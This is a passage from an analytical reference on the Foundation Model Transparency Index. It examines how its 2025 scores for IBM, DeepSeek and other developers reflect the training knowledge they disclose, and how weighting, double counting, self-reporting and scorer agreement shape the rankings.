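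All these figures describe Granite 3.0, which IBM released in 2024, but Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scored Granite 3.3. Under IBM's naming rule, a point release such as 3.3 is an earlier model with new fine-tuning or an updated second phase of initial training. Version 3.1 lengthened the text the model can handle from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, version 3.2 added reasoning that users can switch on and off, and version 3.3 improved mathematical reasoning. The compute figures describe the base of the scored model well but leave out these updates, including the work on reasoning, which a rival in 2025 would probably have been most curious about.

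### What DeepSeek published and what it scored

Stanford CRFM compiled its *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from the company's papers, policies and model pages. The scored model, DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters and writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek described it in a January 2025 paper and a revised version in *Nature* later that year. The company built R1 on V3-Base, an earlier model with its own technical report.

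DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning directly on V3-Base, without showing it any worked examples. The result, R1-Zero, learned to check its own work and to reason at length, but it mixed languages and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek used a longer sequence:

1. It collected thousands of long, readable worked solutions and fine-tuned V3-Base on them. It got the solutions by prompting models for detailed answers and by tidying R1-Zero's outputs, with human annotators polishing the results.
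2. It applied reinforcement learning to reasoning tasks until improvement levelled off.
3. It had this model produce many new answers, kept the good ones, and added examples of writing and factual questions. It then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the combined set of about 800,000 examples.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning on all kinds of requests, to make the model more helpful and less harmful as well as better at reasoning.

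The R1 paper also explains how the learning works. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and a program grades them. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in coding it runs tests. The method, called GRPO, then rates each answer against the rest of its group:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the answer's reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets an A of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. A rare right answer to a hard problem therefore has a strong effect. Comparing answers with each other also means the team doesn't have to train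 a second large model to predict how good an answer should be.

DeepSeek explained some of these choices. It avoided a neural network for grading the reasoning tasks because a model can learn to exploit such a grader. It also reported two approaches that had not worked: rewarding individual steps of the reasoning, and searching through possible solutions as game-playing programs do. The *Nature* version added settings such as the learning rate and the number of answers per problem.

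This account helped DeepSeek earn only four points. The sequence of stages counted towards the points for stages and objectives, and the worked solutions counted towards the two points for synthetic data. IBM earned the same four points by briefly describing four stages and listing five models and their uses. The formula, the grading rules, the failed approaches and the settings added nothing to DeepSeek's score.

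DeepSeek did earn two points for information that is much less useful to a builder. Its policy documents contain a general paragraph about removing personal data, hate speech, pornography, spam and material that may infringe copyright. The scorers accepted this paragraph as disclosing both the methods and the purposes of data processing, though the notes require a company to disclose all its methods. The paragraph describes no method for removing duplicates or judging quality, and DeepSeek got a zero for techniques.

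DeepSeek missed most of the other points for data. It earned 2 of the 12 points for data acquisition, or 17%. It disclosed that V3-Base was trained on web pages and e-books, but not whether it crawled them or took them from existing datasets. It gave the amount of text, 14.8 trillion tokens, and earned the point for size. It also disclosed that it had raised the proportion of mathematics and code, but gave no numbers.

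### Why DeepSeek's compute score is low

DeepSeek earned 4 of the 9 compute points, or 44%. It disclosed its chips, its provider, how long training took and how compute was divided among stages. It scored zero for the number of operations in the final run because it had published GPU-hours instead.

Anyone can make the conversion roughly. According to its technical report, V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the rule of thumb gives

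6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

for initial training, or almost six times IBM's final run (calculation made for this reference). The missing point hides very little. On duration, the scorers made a similar conversion themselves. DeepSeek had stated only that initial training took less than two months, and they worked out 55 days from its figures for each trillion tokens. They then added 12 days for R1 and awarded the point.

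These numbers also show how efficiently the two companies used their chips. DeepSeek trained V3 for 2.664 million GPU-hours, so it performed about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per GPU-hour, roughly 1.8 times IBM's rate (calculation made for this reference). The comparison is rough because the models and chips differ, and because DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process but less precise. Its V3 report explains how to do this without ruining the model. Such knowledge cuts the cost of training, but the index has no indicator for it.

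DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.576 million and that the further training that produced R1 cost $294,000. The scorers gave it a zero because the estimates leave out costs other than compute. The same objection seems to apply to IBM, which got the point. The real difference is that IBM's figure covers experiments, while DeepSeek's covers only the runs that produced the released models and R1-Zero.

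DeepSeek's figures are still useful. Turning V3-Base into R1, including the trial with R1-Zero, took about 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5% of the computation for V3. Adding reasoning therefore takes comparatively little compute for a company that already has a strong base model and knows the method. IBM's experience suggests that DeepSeek used several times more compute than that to find the method, but no public total confirms this.

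**What DeepSeek withheld.** It did not publish:

- a list of its data sources, or the shares of each language and subject;
- the tools and thresholds for filtering its text;
- the 800,000 examples, or the problems it used for reinforcement learning;
- the code for training R1;
- the total compute and cost including experiments.

These gaps are a serious problem for anyone training a model from scratch, but much less so for a team that starts with DeepSeek's weights, because the weights already contain the result of the first and most expensive stage of training.

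### What a team could build from each

A competent team could use IBM's disclosures to go a long way towards rebuilding a small general-purpose model from scratch. It could download most of the named public datasets, filter web text by IBM's recipe, copy the architecture from the published file and adapt an open version of the training code. It would have to replace IBM's private data and choose its own data mixture. At IBM's prices, the final run of initial training would cost about $1.9 million. The result would probably be similar to Granite 3.0, though nobody has built one to confirm this.

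That result would be much weaker than R1. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult math competition, IBM reported a score of 8% for Granite, while DeepSeek reported 80% for R1. On MATH-500, a broader mathematics test, the scores were 69% and 97%. Each company ran its own tests, and R1 is more than 80 times as large, so the comparison doesn't show whose method is better. But because R1 is the stronger model, an ambitious rival could still find DeepSeek's partial account more useful than IBM's nearly complete one.

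A team could not rebuild V3-Base from DeepSeek's disclosures, because the model's training text is largely unknown. But a team with enough chips could download V3-Base and repeat the reasoning stages, or apply the method to its own base model. DeepSeek's runs for R1 and R1-Zero used 512 chips for 12 days. For a team that already has a strong base model, the R1 paper would be more useful than all of IBM's 34 upstream answers, though the team would still have to write its own problems and grading programs.

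## How equal weights shape the ranking

DeepSeek ranks eighth of 13 companies in the 2025 edition, four places below Anthropic, even though it earned 11 points on the 34 upstream indicators and Anthropic earned three. Anthropic ranks higher overall because every indicator counts equally and most indicators are not about training.

The score is a plain sum:

S = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀

Each x is 1 if the company earned that indicator and 0 if it didn't. The formula contains no explicit weights, but they appear as soon as the indicators are grouped by subject:

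S = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … + nₖpₖ

A company's points from a group of indicators equal the number of indicators in the group multiplied by the share the company earned. A company that earns a third of the compute indicators gains three points, while one that earns a third of the methods indicators gains one. A subject's weight is therefore the number of indicators the researchers wrote for it.

### How the points are divided

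**Points available in the 2025 edition**

| Part of the index | Groups and their points | Total |
|---|---|---:|
| Upstream | Data acquisition 12, compute 9, data properties 5, data processing 3, methods 3, other resources 2 | 34 |
| Model | Release 8, risks 5, mitigations 5, model information 4, access 4, capabilities 4 | 30 |
| Downstream | Impact 7, monitoring after release 7, usage data 5, acceptable use policy 5, downstream mitigations 5, model behaviour policy 4, accountability 3 | 36 |

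The three parts have nearly equal numbers of points, as they did in the first two editions (32, 33 and 35), but the groups within them do not. Data has 20 points in all. Methods, the group closest to what people usually mean by knowing how to train a model, has three, as does Accountability, which covers oversight bodies, whistleblower protection and commitments to governments.

Companies with similar totals can therefore have disclosed very different things. OpenAI scored 35 and DeepSeek 32, but according to Wan and colleagues, the two have the same result on only 53 of the 100 indicators. This means OpenAI earned 25 points that DeepSeek missed, and DeepSeek earned 22 that OpenAI missed (calculation made for this reference).

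### A ranking on data, compute and methods

Wan and colleagues publish each company's percentage score for 15 of the 19 groups. Multiplying a percentage by the number of indicators in the group gives the points. For example, DeepSeek's 17% on data acquisition is 2 points out of 12. Adding the points for data acquisition, data properties and compute gives a score out of 26.

The published table leaves out data processing and methods, which are worth six points in total. Three company reports give the missing scores directly. IBM earned all six points, and DeepSeek earned four. Amazon earned three, one for processing and two for methods.

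The other companies' points can be worked out from their totals. Meta's points in the 15 published groups add up to 31, its full score, so it earned none in the omitted groups. Subtracting the published points from the full score also narrows the range for every other company. The published mean, median and standard deviation of the upstream scores, along with Wan and colleagues' comments on individual companies, then determine all but one point, which belongs to either Writer or AI21 Labs.

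**The 2025 ranking on all indicators and on training alone (calculation made for this reference)**

| Company | All indicators (100) | Rank | Data acquisition, data properties and compute (26) | Rank | With processing and methods (32) | Rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IBM | 95 | 1 | 26 | 1 | 32 | 1 |
| Writer | 72 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 21 or 22 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 3 | 13 | 3 | 17 or 18 | 3 |
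| Anthropic | 46 | 4 | 3 | 8= | 3 | 9 |
| Google | 41 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Amazon | 39 | 6 | 3 | 8= | 6 | 7= |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | 1 | 10= | 1 | 10= |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 8 | 7 | 4= | 11 | 4 |
| Meta | 31 | 9 | 7 | 4= | 7 | 6 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 7= |
| Mistral | 18 | 11 | 0 | 12= | 0 | 12= |
| Midjourney | 14 | 12= | 0 | 12= | 0 | 12= |
| xAI | 14 | 12= | 1 | 10= | 1 | 10= |

The totals in the second column add up to 529, which gives the published mean of 40.69. One passage in the 2025 paper instead lists Anthropic at 43 and Meta at 28. Those scores would make the mean 40.23, which may be where the abstract's 40 comes from. But Meta has more than 28 points in the published table. Bommasani and colleagues also report on the index's website that Meta fell 29 points from its 2024 score of 60, which again gives 31.

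IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs keep the top three places under every count, but the order below them changes. On the 26-point score, DeepSeek rises from eighth to joint fourth and Anthropic falls from fourth to joint eighth. With processing and methods included, DeepSeek is fourth on its own and Anthropic is ninth. OpenAI drops from seventh to joint tenth.

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, with 1 for identical orderings and 0 for no relation. The correlation between the full ranking and the 32-point ranking is 0.79 for all 13 companies, but only 0.53 without the top three (calculated for this reference). Both figures overstate the agreement, because the 32 points are part of the 100 used for the full ranking.

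The training-only ranking also has weaknesses, because it too counts every point equally. xAI earned its only upstream point by disclosing that it trained on its own computers. Alibaba, Amazon and Google each earned their only compute point the same way.

Amazon earned its two methods points by naming four stages: initial training, fine-tuning on worked examples, training a reward model on human preferences, and a final round of preference optimisation. It gave each stage a general aim, such as better prediction of the next token. Most large language models of the period went through similar stages. DeepSeek earned the same two points with a paper that explains its grading rules and two approaches that failed. The 11 to 6 score on training therefore probably understates how much more DeepSeek disclosed than Amazon.

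### How far the weights would have to change

Anthropic leads DeepSeek by 14 points in the full index, and the parts show where the lead comes from:

| Company | Upstream (34) | Model (30) | Downstream (36) | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 3 | 17 | 26 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 11 | 14 | 7 | 32 |

Anthropic earned full marks on its acceptable use policy, model behaviour policy and downstream mitigations. DeepSeek earned no marks on usage data, impact, downstream mitigations or monitoring after release. Someone deciding whether to build a product on one of their models may care more about these differences in disclosure than about training, but they have almost no bearing on whether an outsider could train a similar model.

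Suppose the 32 questions on data, compute and methods together had weight w, and the other 68 had the rest. DeepSeek would overtake Anthropic when

w × 11/32 + (1 − w) × 21/68 > w × 3/32 + (1 − w) × 43/68

which requires w to be above 0.56 (calculation made for this reference). In the index it is 0.32. Small adjustments would therefore leave Anthropic ahead, and only a reader who cares more about training than about everything else combined would put DeepSeek first.

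A group's weight also differs from its influence on the ranking. An indicator doesn't affect the ranking if every company earns the point for it or none does. All 13 companies earned the points for change logs and terms of use, and none earned the point for overlap between training and test data. A group has more influence when companies' scores in it vary widely and companies with higher scores in it also tend to have higher totals.

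One way to measure this influence is to divide the variance of the total scores among the three parts, crediting each part with its covariance with the total:

influence of a part = cov(part, S) / var(S)

**Share of the variation in total scores (calculation made for this reference)**

| Companies | Upstream | Model | Downstream |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 13 | 40% | 26% | 34% |
| The ten below the top three | 17% | 36% | 46% |

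Across all the companies, upstream disclosure affects total scores slightly more than you would expect from its 34 points, mainly because IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs are far ahead on it. Among the other ten, which include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, it accounts for about a sixth of the variation in total scores. Differences among these ten mostly reflect what they disclose about policies, risks and use.

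### Why related questions count more than once

In the data repository of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the researchers call it "a composite index", meaning a single number built from many separate measures. A known problem with such numbers is double counting. If two questions tend to get the same answer, whatever causes both answers counts twice in the total.

The arithmetic is short. For two indicators,

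var(x₁ + x₂) = var(x₁) + var(x₂) + 2 cov(x₁, x₂)

If two indicators each have variance v, their sum has variance 2v when the answers are unrelated, because the last term is zero, and 4v when the answers always agree. For k indicators, the variance is kv when they are unrelated and k²v when they are identical. Identical indicators therefore spread the companies' scores further apart than the same number of unrelated ones.

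The 2025 edition has a clear case. Only IBM and Writer earned the points for:

- compute in the final training run;
- compute including experiments;
- energy;
- water;
- the cost of the model;
- the compute and time needed to run the finished model on a stated task.

These six indicators affect the ranking as a single question worth six points would. The variance of their combined score is six times what it would be if a different, unrelated pair of companies had earned each one (calculated for this reference).

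Whether this is a fault depends on why the answers agree. IBM's compute, energy and water figures come from one count of chip-hours, so three points there reward roughly one piece of information about training. A model's cost and its running speed are separate facts, and their points probably go together because a company willing to publish one will publish the other. Counting that willingness several times may be acceptable in a measure of a company's general openness, but a measure of how much training knowledge is public would count some of it twice.

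Other indicators are nested, so a company can hardly earn the more detailed one without the basic one. Eight companies list their post-training safety measures, and five of those also match the measures to particular risks. The three indicators on data processing are similarly nested. Amazon earned one point for mentioning filtering, deduplication and enrichment. DeepSeek earned two points, and IBM earned all three with much more detail.

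Nesting restores some of the gradation lost in yes-or-no scoring, but it also gives a subject with three steps three times the weight of a subject with one. Training code has only one step, so disclosing the complete program scores no higher than disclosing a simplified version.

### The critique of October 2023

Within days of the index's launch, Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023) that the researchers gave some topics more weight by asking several questions about them. Their examples included two questions on outside access to data, three on a model's limitations, and one on evaluating unintentional harm plus another on letting outsiders repeat the evaluation. By their count, common elements of machine learning research appeared from one to six or seven times. They objected that the index's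 2023 paper never discussed how this affected the scores.

Their broader complaint was that the index measured how well a company documents a commercial product. Researchers usually call a project transparent if it releases its data, model and evaluation procedures. Lambert and the other critics calculated that a project that put those first could score as low as 30%. OpenAI's GPT-4 had earned half the points for methods and basic model properties, but they would have given it zero because, in their view, OpenAI had disclosed nothing of substance about how it made the model.

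Their main example was BLOOM-Z, a model from the BigScience research project that the 2023 edition scored under the name of Hugging Face. They rescored it at 87%, at a time when the highest official score for any model was 54. They gave several kinds of reason:

- **Missed information.** The scorers had marked BLOOM-Z as not disclosing who owned its computers, though its paper did so. The critics made the same complaint about details of the data.
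- **Licences.** BLOOM-Z came with a licence restricting how people may use it. The critics argued that the scorers should have accepted this licence as a usage policy, and counted at least seven points wrongly lost.
- **Questions that don't fit.** They found more than ten questions that made no sense for a freely downloadable research model, such as how many people it affects or which industries use it. Hugging Face had no way to know.
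- **Privacy.** A small group of named researchers had done the data work for BLOOM-Z. The questions on data workers' wages and locations would have required them to publish their own.

The four critics disclosed that they had all worked on the BLOOM-Z project or belonged to institutions involved in it, so they had a stake in the result. Anyone can check the missed information against the BLOOM-Z paper, so their stake is no reason to dismiss it. Their stake matters more for the licence and the questions that didn't fit, where the points depend on a judgement about what ought to count. A fair comparison between the 87% and the other 2023 scores would require rescoring all ten models by the same rules.

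The complaint about GPT-4 is harder to answer by the index's own standards. If a company can earn half the methods points without disclosing anything useful about its methods, the points are too easy to get, whatever their weight. Adding more questions of the same kind would make the problem worse.

Lambert and the others also predicted that companies would treat the index as a checklist and hire people to write documents for it. This would favour large companies, which can afford the staff. The 2025 results don't fit that prediction well, since two startups, Writer and AI21 Labs, scored far above Google, Amazon and Meta. IBM's first place fits it better, because almost all of its answers follow the format of the sample answer the researchers supplied.

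### What the 2025 revision fixed

Wan and colleagues thank Lambert for reviewing the 2025 indicators, and several changes match the critique. They don't present the revision as a reply to the critique, so some matches may be coincidental.

The researchers now score only companies, reasoning that non-profit and academic developers work differently. A project like BLOOM-Z would no longer be ranked against commercial services on questions written for those services. The researchers also make an allowance for developers that depend on a cloud provider for their energy figures, which addresses the critics' worry about small teams. They merged the old groups on risks, limitations and trustworthiness into one group of five questions, and reduced the questions on outside access to data from two to one.

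OpenAI's result also changed. It earned none of the four model information points and none of the three methods points for o3 (the methods figure was calculated for this reference). The critics had wanted this score for GPT-4. But a company can still earn most of the methods points with a general outline, as Amazon did with two of the three.

The revision kept one point per indicator, so the researchers still set the weights by choosing which topics to split and which to merge. They replaced one indicator on data sources with two, one on languages and one on subject areas. They also replaced two indicators on companies' descriptions of their models' capabilities with a single, stricter one. There is a sensible reason for each change, but the first doubles the weight of its topic and the second halves it. Changes on this scale affect most of the index, since only nine of the 100 indicators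 stayed the same.

Releasing a model's weights still earns one point. The critics considered the release central, because without the weights outsiders can't check many of a company's other claims. Counting it as only one point does less harm to the measurement of practical training knowledge, since the weights reveal little about how the model was trained.

The critics had also asked for error bars, to show how often the scorers disagreed. The 2025 paper reports the overall rate of disagreement but gives no range for any company's score. The 138 initial disagreements average between ten and eleven per company. If a coin toss had settled each one, a typical company's total would have moved by about 1.6 points in either direction (calculation made for this reference). Discussion between the scorers should be more reliable than a coin toss, but Google's two-point lead over Amazon and DeepSeek's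 one-point lead over Meta are still too small to support a ranking.

### Why no weighting is neutral

The case for equal weights is mostly practical. Anyone can check the sum, and the researchers don't have to defend a claim that water use matters half as much as wages. They also can't tilt the ranking towards a favoured company by adjusting weights after seeing the scores. They publish the individual scores for anyone to reuse, so a reader who disagrees with the weights can calculate a different total.

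The index weights each question equally, but it could instead weight each group equally, however many questions the group has. Wan and colleagues' table of group scores gives each company's average across the 15 groups. Ranked by that average, the top four companies keep their places, but Amazon (42%) passes Google (40%), and Meta (37%) passes DeepSeek (33%). The average is even less suited to judging training knowledge than the total score is, because only three of the 15 groups are upstream. Those groups make up 20% of the average, while upstream questions make up 26% of the total.

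The training-only ranking is just as sensitive to weighting. If data acquisition, data properties and compute each count for a third, DeepSeek passes Meta, 27% to 25%, and Alibaba passes Google, 16% to 15% (calculation made for this reference). Google and Meta do better when every question counts the same because each earned four points in data acquisition, which has almost half of the 26 questions.

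A statistical correction for double counting could reduce the weight of questions whose answers usually agree, such as the six on which only IBM and Writer earned points, but it would not settle the weighting either. With 13 companies, a change in what one or two disclose could alter the correlations and therefore the weights. The correction would also treat questions as redundant because their answers agree. For example, it would reduce the weight of the question about a model's cost because the same two companies disclosed their water use, though neither figure can substitute for the other.

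Weights could instead reflect a purpose, such as showing how much practical training knowledge companies disclose. The natural measure would then be how much time and money each disclosure would save a competent team. By that standard, the type and quantity of chips would count for little, and working code would count for far more than one point. Nobody has measured these savings across the 100 indicators, so the weights would be estimates. Reweighting also can't account for information that no indicator covers. For example, IBM used 17% of its compute to tune its training settings, but no indicator requires a company to publish the settings it chose.

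## How self-reporting changes the scores

In the 2025 edition, the seven companies that wrote their own reports scored 54 on average, and the six whose reports the researchers compiled scored 25 (averages calculated for this reference). Some of this gap comes from information that no outsider could have found, and some probably comes from companies that would have disclosed little under any procedure. Whether a company wrote its own report matters when judging missing training knowledge, because a company that never filled in the form may have little worth hiding.

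### How the answers reach the scorers

In 2023, the first round of scoring relied on a web search with a fixed protocol, and the companies took no part. They then had two weeks to contest their scores. Bommasani and colleagues list several drawbacks of relying on a search. It can miss documents, and it takes a great deal of work. Scorers also have to judge whether a passage written for another purpose answers the question, and companies aren't invited to disclose anything new.

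For the 2024 index, the researchers asked developers to supply the information themselves. Each developer chose its flagship model and sent in a report on all 100 indicators in February 2024. The researchers scored the reports in March and discussed the scores with the developers in April, by email and video call. Developers could still add information then, and each checked its final report before publication.

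Self-reporting can also lower a company's score. In 2023 the researchers sometimes found a passage that met an indicator even though the company didn't think it did. In 2024 they accepted blank answers and scored them zero.

A company can also influence its score somewhat by choosing which model to treat as its flagship. The researchers told companies to consider resources spent, capabilities and impact on society, but they acknowledge that they couldn't check the choice and that a company might pick its most transparent model. In 2025, companies consulted the researchers when choosing.

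The 2025 edition combined company self-reports with the researchers' own searches. Stanford CRFM (2025) lists IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta as having submitted their own reports. The companies had four weeks, plus up to two more on request, to collect answers from different departments and clear them for release. For Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, the researchers went back to searching company websites, code repositories, model cards, papers and reports to regulators. A Chinese speaker on the team did an extra round of searching for Alibaba and DeepSeek, and an AI agent searched separately for all six.

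### Scoring and replies

The two researchers who score each answer agreed more often in 2025 than in the earlier editions.

**Agreement between scorers before discussion (last column calculated for this reference)**

| Edition | Source of the answers | Answers scored | Agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | Public search | 1,000 | 85.2% | 0.68 |
| 2024 | 14 company-prepared reports | 1,400 | 85.3% | 0.70 |
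| 2025 | 7 company-prepared and 6 team-prepared reports | 1,300 | 89.4% | 0.78 |

The correction is needed because two people who scored at random would also agree about half the time. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. In 2025, companies earned 40.7% of all available points. Two scorers awarding points at random at that rate would agree on 0.407² + 0.593² ≈ 0.517 of the answers, so κ is (0.894 − 0.517) / (1 − 0.517) ≈ 0.78. The values are approximate because they use final rather than first-round scores.

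Sample answers, which the researchers first supplied in 2025, may partly explain that year's improvement. Wan and colleagues say the samples made companies' answers more uniform. Blank answers in the team-prepared reports may also have helped, since two scorers will rarely disagree about a blank.

High agreement means that members of one team read the criteria in the same way. In 2024 the researchers suggested that later editions might use scorers from outside the team, but team members did the scoring again in 2025. The two Stanford institutes that house the index have partnerships with Google and IBM. Wan and colleagues disclose this and state that it did not affect the results. The published reports give the answers and the scorers' reasons, so anyone can score the answers again instead of relying on that statement alone.

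After the first round in 2025, the researchers sent all 13 companies their scored reports and gave them a week to respond initially, though many exchanges went on longer. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. A few of the changes came from the researchers applying their criteria more consistently.

A total of 68 points across seven companies gives the average of 9.71, but no whole number of points across 13 companies does. The average therefore probably covers only the companies that wrote reports. If so, their mean score was about 44 before they replied and 54 afterwards (calculation made for this reference).

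AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points, and finished with 66. Without that gain it would have scored 47, one point above Anthropic's final score. The average gain is larger than all but two of the gaps between neighbouring companies in the 2025 ranking, so a company's willingness to argue for a higher score can easily change its rank.

### What companies added in 2024

In 2024, developers made an average of 16.6 new disclosures each (233 in all), which added an average of 14.2 points to their scores, about a quarter of the average total. The remaining disclosures received no points. For example, several companies gave an assurance that their data workers' wages exceeded the local minimum, but this did not meet the threshold.

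Developers varied widely around the averages. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer got roughly half their points from new information. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting machine-generated content because the tool wasn't accurate enough.

Three companies provide a fairly clean test of self-reporting's effect, because the researchers scored the same model from each in both 2023 and 2024, using the same indicators and thresholds.

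| Company | Model | Change in score, 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---:|
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | +50 |
| Meta | Llama 2 | +6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | +1 |

AI21 Labs gained six of the seven compute points and went from none of the methods points to all of them. It hadn't changed the way it trained Jurassic-2, which was already on the market in 2023, so its earlier zeros were mostly for information it was willing to publish when asked. OpenAI received the same request and disclosed almost nothing more about GPT-4. A zero from a public search can mean that a company won't disclose the information or that nobody has asked for it, and the score doesn't distinguish the two.

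The new disclosures were mostly about data labour, compute and usage policies. Six companies disclosed the amount of compute for the first time, four the duration, four the energy use, three the hardware, three the hardware's owner and two the carbon emissions. The average compute score rose from 17% to 51%. These compute details are all facts in the sense used here, and a company can look them up and publish them without explaining how it chose its data mixture or settings. The score could therefore rise a lot while useful training knowledge increases much less.

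### Company-prepared and team-prepared reports in 2025

The gap between the two kinds of report in 2025 is widest on the upstream indicators.

**Average points in 2025 by who prepared the report (calculation made for this reference)**

| Part of the index | Company-prepared | Team-prepared | Team-prepared as a share of company-prepared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Upstream (34) | 14.0 | 3.5 | 25% |
| Model (30) | 17.1 | 9.8 | 57% |
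| Downstream (36) | 23.0 | 11.7 | 51% |
| Total (100) | 54.1 | 25.0 | 46% |

The last column clears up a confusing sentence in the 2025 paper. Wan and colleagues write that companies that did not prepare reports scored on 25% of the upstream indicators, 57% of the model indicators and 51% of the downstream ones. Taken literally, these figures would give those companies an average total of

0.25 × 34 + 0.57 × 30 + 0.51 × 36 ≈ 44 points

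when their actual average was 25. All three percentages match the ratios in the table, so that is almost certainly what they are. The six companies earned about 10% of the upstream points available to them.

The researchers also report that, for 59% of the upstream indicators (20 of 34), only company-prepared reports earned a point. The same was true for 17% of the model indicators (5 of 30) and 22% of the downstream indicators (8 of 36).

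The 59% is also easy to misread. IBM earned every upstream point, so an upstream indicator falls into this category whenever all six team-prepared reports missed it, even if the other six reporting companies missed it too. For example, only IBM named its sources of licensed data.

Writing a report did not in itself make a company open about training. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs earned 76 of the 98 upstream points earned by the seven companies that prepared reports. The other four, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, averaged 5.5 points, only two more than the average for companies that wrote no report. OpenAI earned one point, though it had weeks to prepare its answers. DeepSeek earned 11 points, more than any of these four, entirely from the researchers' search (all calculations made for this reference).

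Still, a few questions are nearly impossible to answer from outside the company. Companies rarely publish an organisation chart with headcounts for a model team, and only IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs earned that point. A search also depends on the documents a company has published. According to Stanford HAI, Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5. Both companies reported for themselves, but if they had declined, the researchers would have had less to search than they had for DeepSeek.

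### Effort or openness

Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Companies that write reports can include information that was not public, and companies that decline may be less open in general. To look for the second effect, they compared the groups on six indicators that require a company to have released something publicly, which a search should find no matter who prepares the report. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5.

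The published results make it possible to reconstruct most of this comparison.

**Points on the six public indicators (calculation made for this reference)**

| Indicator | Seven company-prepared reports | Six team-prepared reports |
|---|---:|---:|
| Change log | 7 | 6 |
| Terms of use | 7 | 6 |
| Open weights | 3 | 2 |
| Code access | 1 | 0 |
| Access to intermediate tokens, and documentation for responsible use (two indicators) | 14 of 14 | 7 of 12 |
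| Total | 32 | 21 |
| Average per company | 4.6 | 3.5 |

Two indicators that don't concern training account for more than three quarters of the difference between the groups. One covers intermediate tokens, which are the text a reasoning model produces before its answer, and the other covers documentation.

The size of the effect also depends on which indicators are counted. Over all six, the companies without reports earned 77% as many points as the others. But every company earned the points for change logs and terms of use, so these two indicators can't reveal any difference in openness. Without them, the companies with reports averaged 2.6 points and those without averaged 1.5, or 58% as many. On the whole index, the companies without reports earned 46% as many points as the others. General openness would explain less than half of that gap using the 77% figure, and most of it using the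 58% figure.

Thirteen companies and six indicators are too few to settle which is closer. The comparison supports the modest claim that companies that declined to report also tended to publish somewhat less. It provides almost no evidence about openness on training, because code access is the only upstream indicator among the six and only IBM earned it.

Among the companies that wrote no report, Wan and colleagues name Anthropic and DeepSeek as having taken part in the response phase, when companies could reply to their first scores. Anthropic finished with 46 points and DeepSeek with 32. The others, Alibaba, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI, took the bottom four places, with an average of 18. This pattern fits both explanations, because replying can earn points and a company that cares about disclosure is more likely to reply.

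### How the search agent compared with people

For the six team-prepared reports, an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 repeated the researchers' search. It could run up to ten web searches per indicator on the company's own sites and read PDFs. It also proposed scores, but the researchers used only its evidence and explanations. They then marked whether the agent or the human team had found more relevant information for each indicator.

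**Indicators on which one side found more, all six companies together (calculated for this reference from published averages)**

| Part of the index | Humans found more | Agent found more |
|---|---:|---:|
| Upstream | 17 | 3 |
| Model | 15 | 23 |
| Downstream | 16 | 52 |
| Total | 48 | 78 |

The agent did better overall, but people did far better on the upstream indicators. Wan and colleagues think this is because upstream information is usually deep inside a few long documents, which a searcher has to read closely and understand. Information about usage policies and products is scattered over many pages, and the agent found more of it than people did. Alibaba accounts for 8 of the 17 upstream cases in which the agent did worse than people.

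The researchers' mistakes were mostly oversights. The agent overlooked information too, but it also returned material that only appeared to answer the question, and it took an expert to recognize this.

The agent found extra upstream information in only 3 of 204 cases (34 indicators for each of six companies), so the low upstream scores don't seem to be due to human searchers missing much. But the agent was weak on these questions, so its search is a poor check on theirs, and a current model might find more. The researchers also counted relevant information whether or not it earned a point, so some of the agent's extra finds may not have changed any score.

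### Who took part

The share of approached companies that sent reports fell from 74% in 2024 (14 of 19) to 30% in 2025 (7 of 23), as Bommasani and colleagues note on the index's website. In 2024, 01.AI, Cohere, Databricks, Inflection and xAI sent no report and received no score. All seven companies that reported in 2025 had also reported in 2024.

This time the researchers scored six of the companies that did not send reports, chosen for their importance to the industry. They did not score ten others, nine of which the 2025 paper names. Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple, Adobe, Baidu, Cohere and 01.AI declined to send reports, and Stability AI and Zhipu AI did not respond. Microsoft and Stability AI had sent reports in 2024.

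One company said it declined because it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third thought this kind of transparency didn't suit a company that sells to other businesses, though the three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all do.

Microsoft has no score, so the ranking doesn't show whether it discloses more or less about training than Google. Nvidia has no score either, although it has released a Nemotron base model that another team could post-train. The 13 scored companies don't represent the industry as a whole, because seven volunteered and the researchers picked the other six. The average could have been quite different with the missing ten included.

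### What the scorers check, and what they don't

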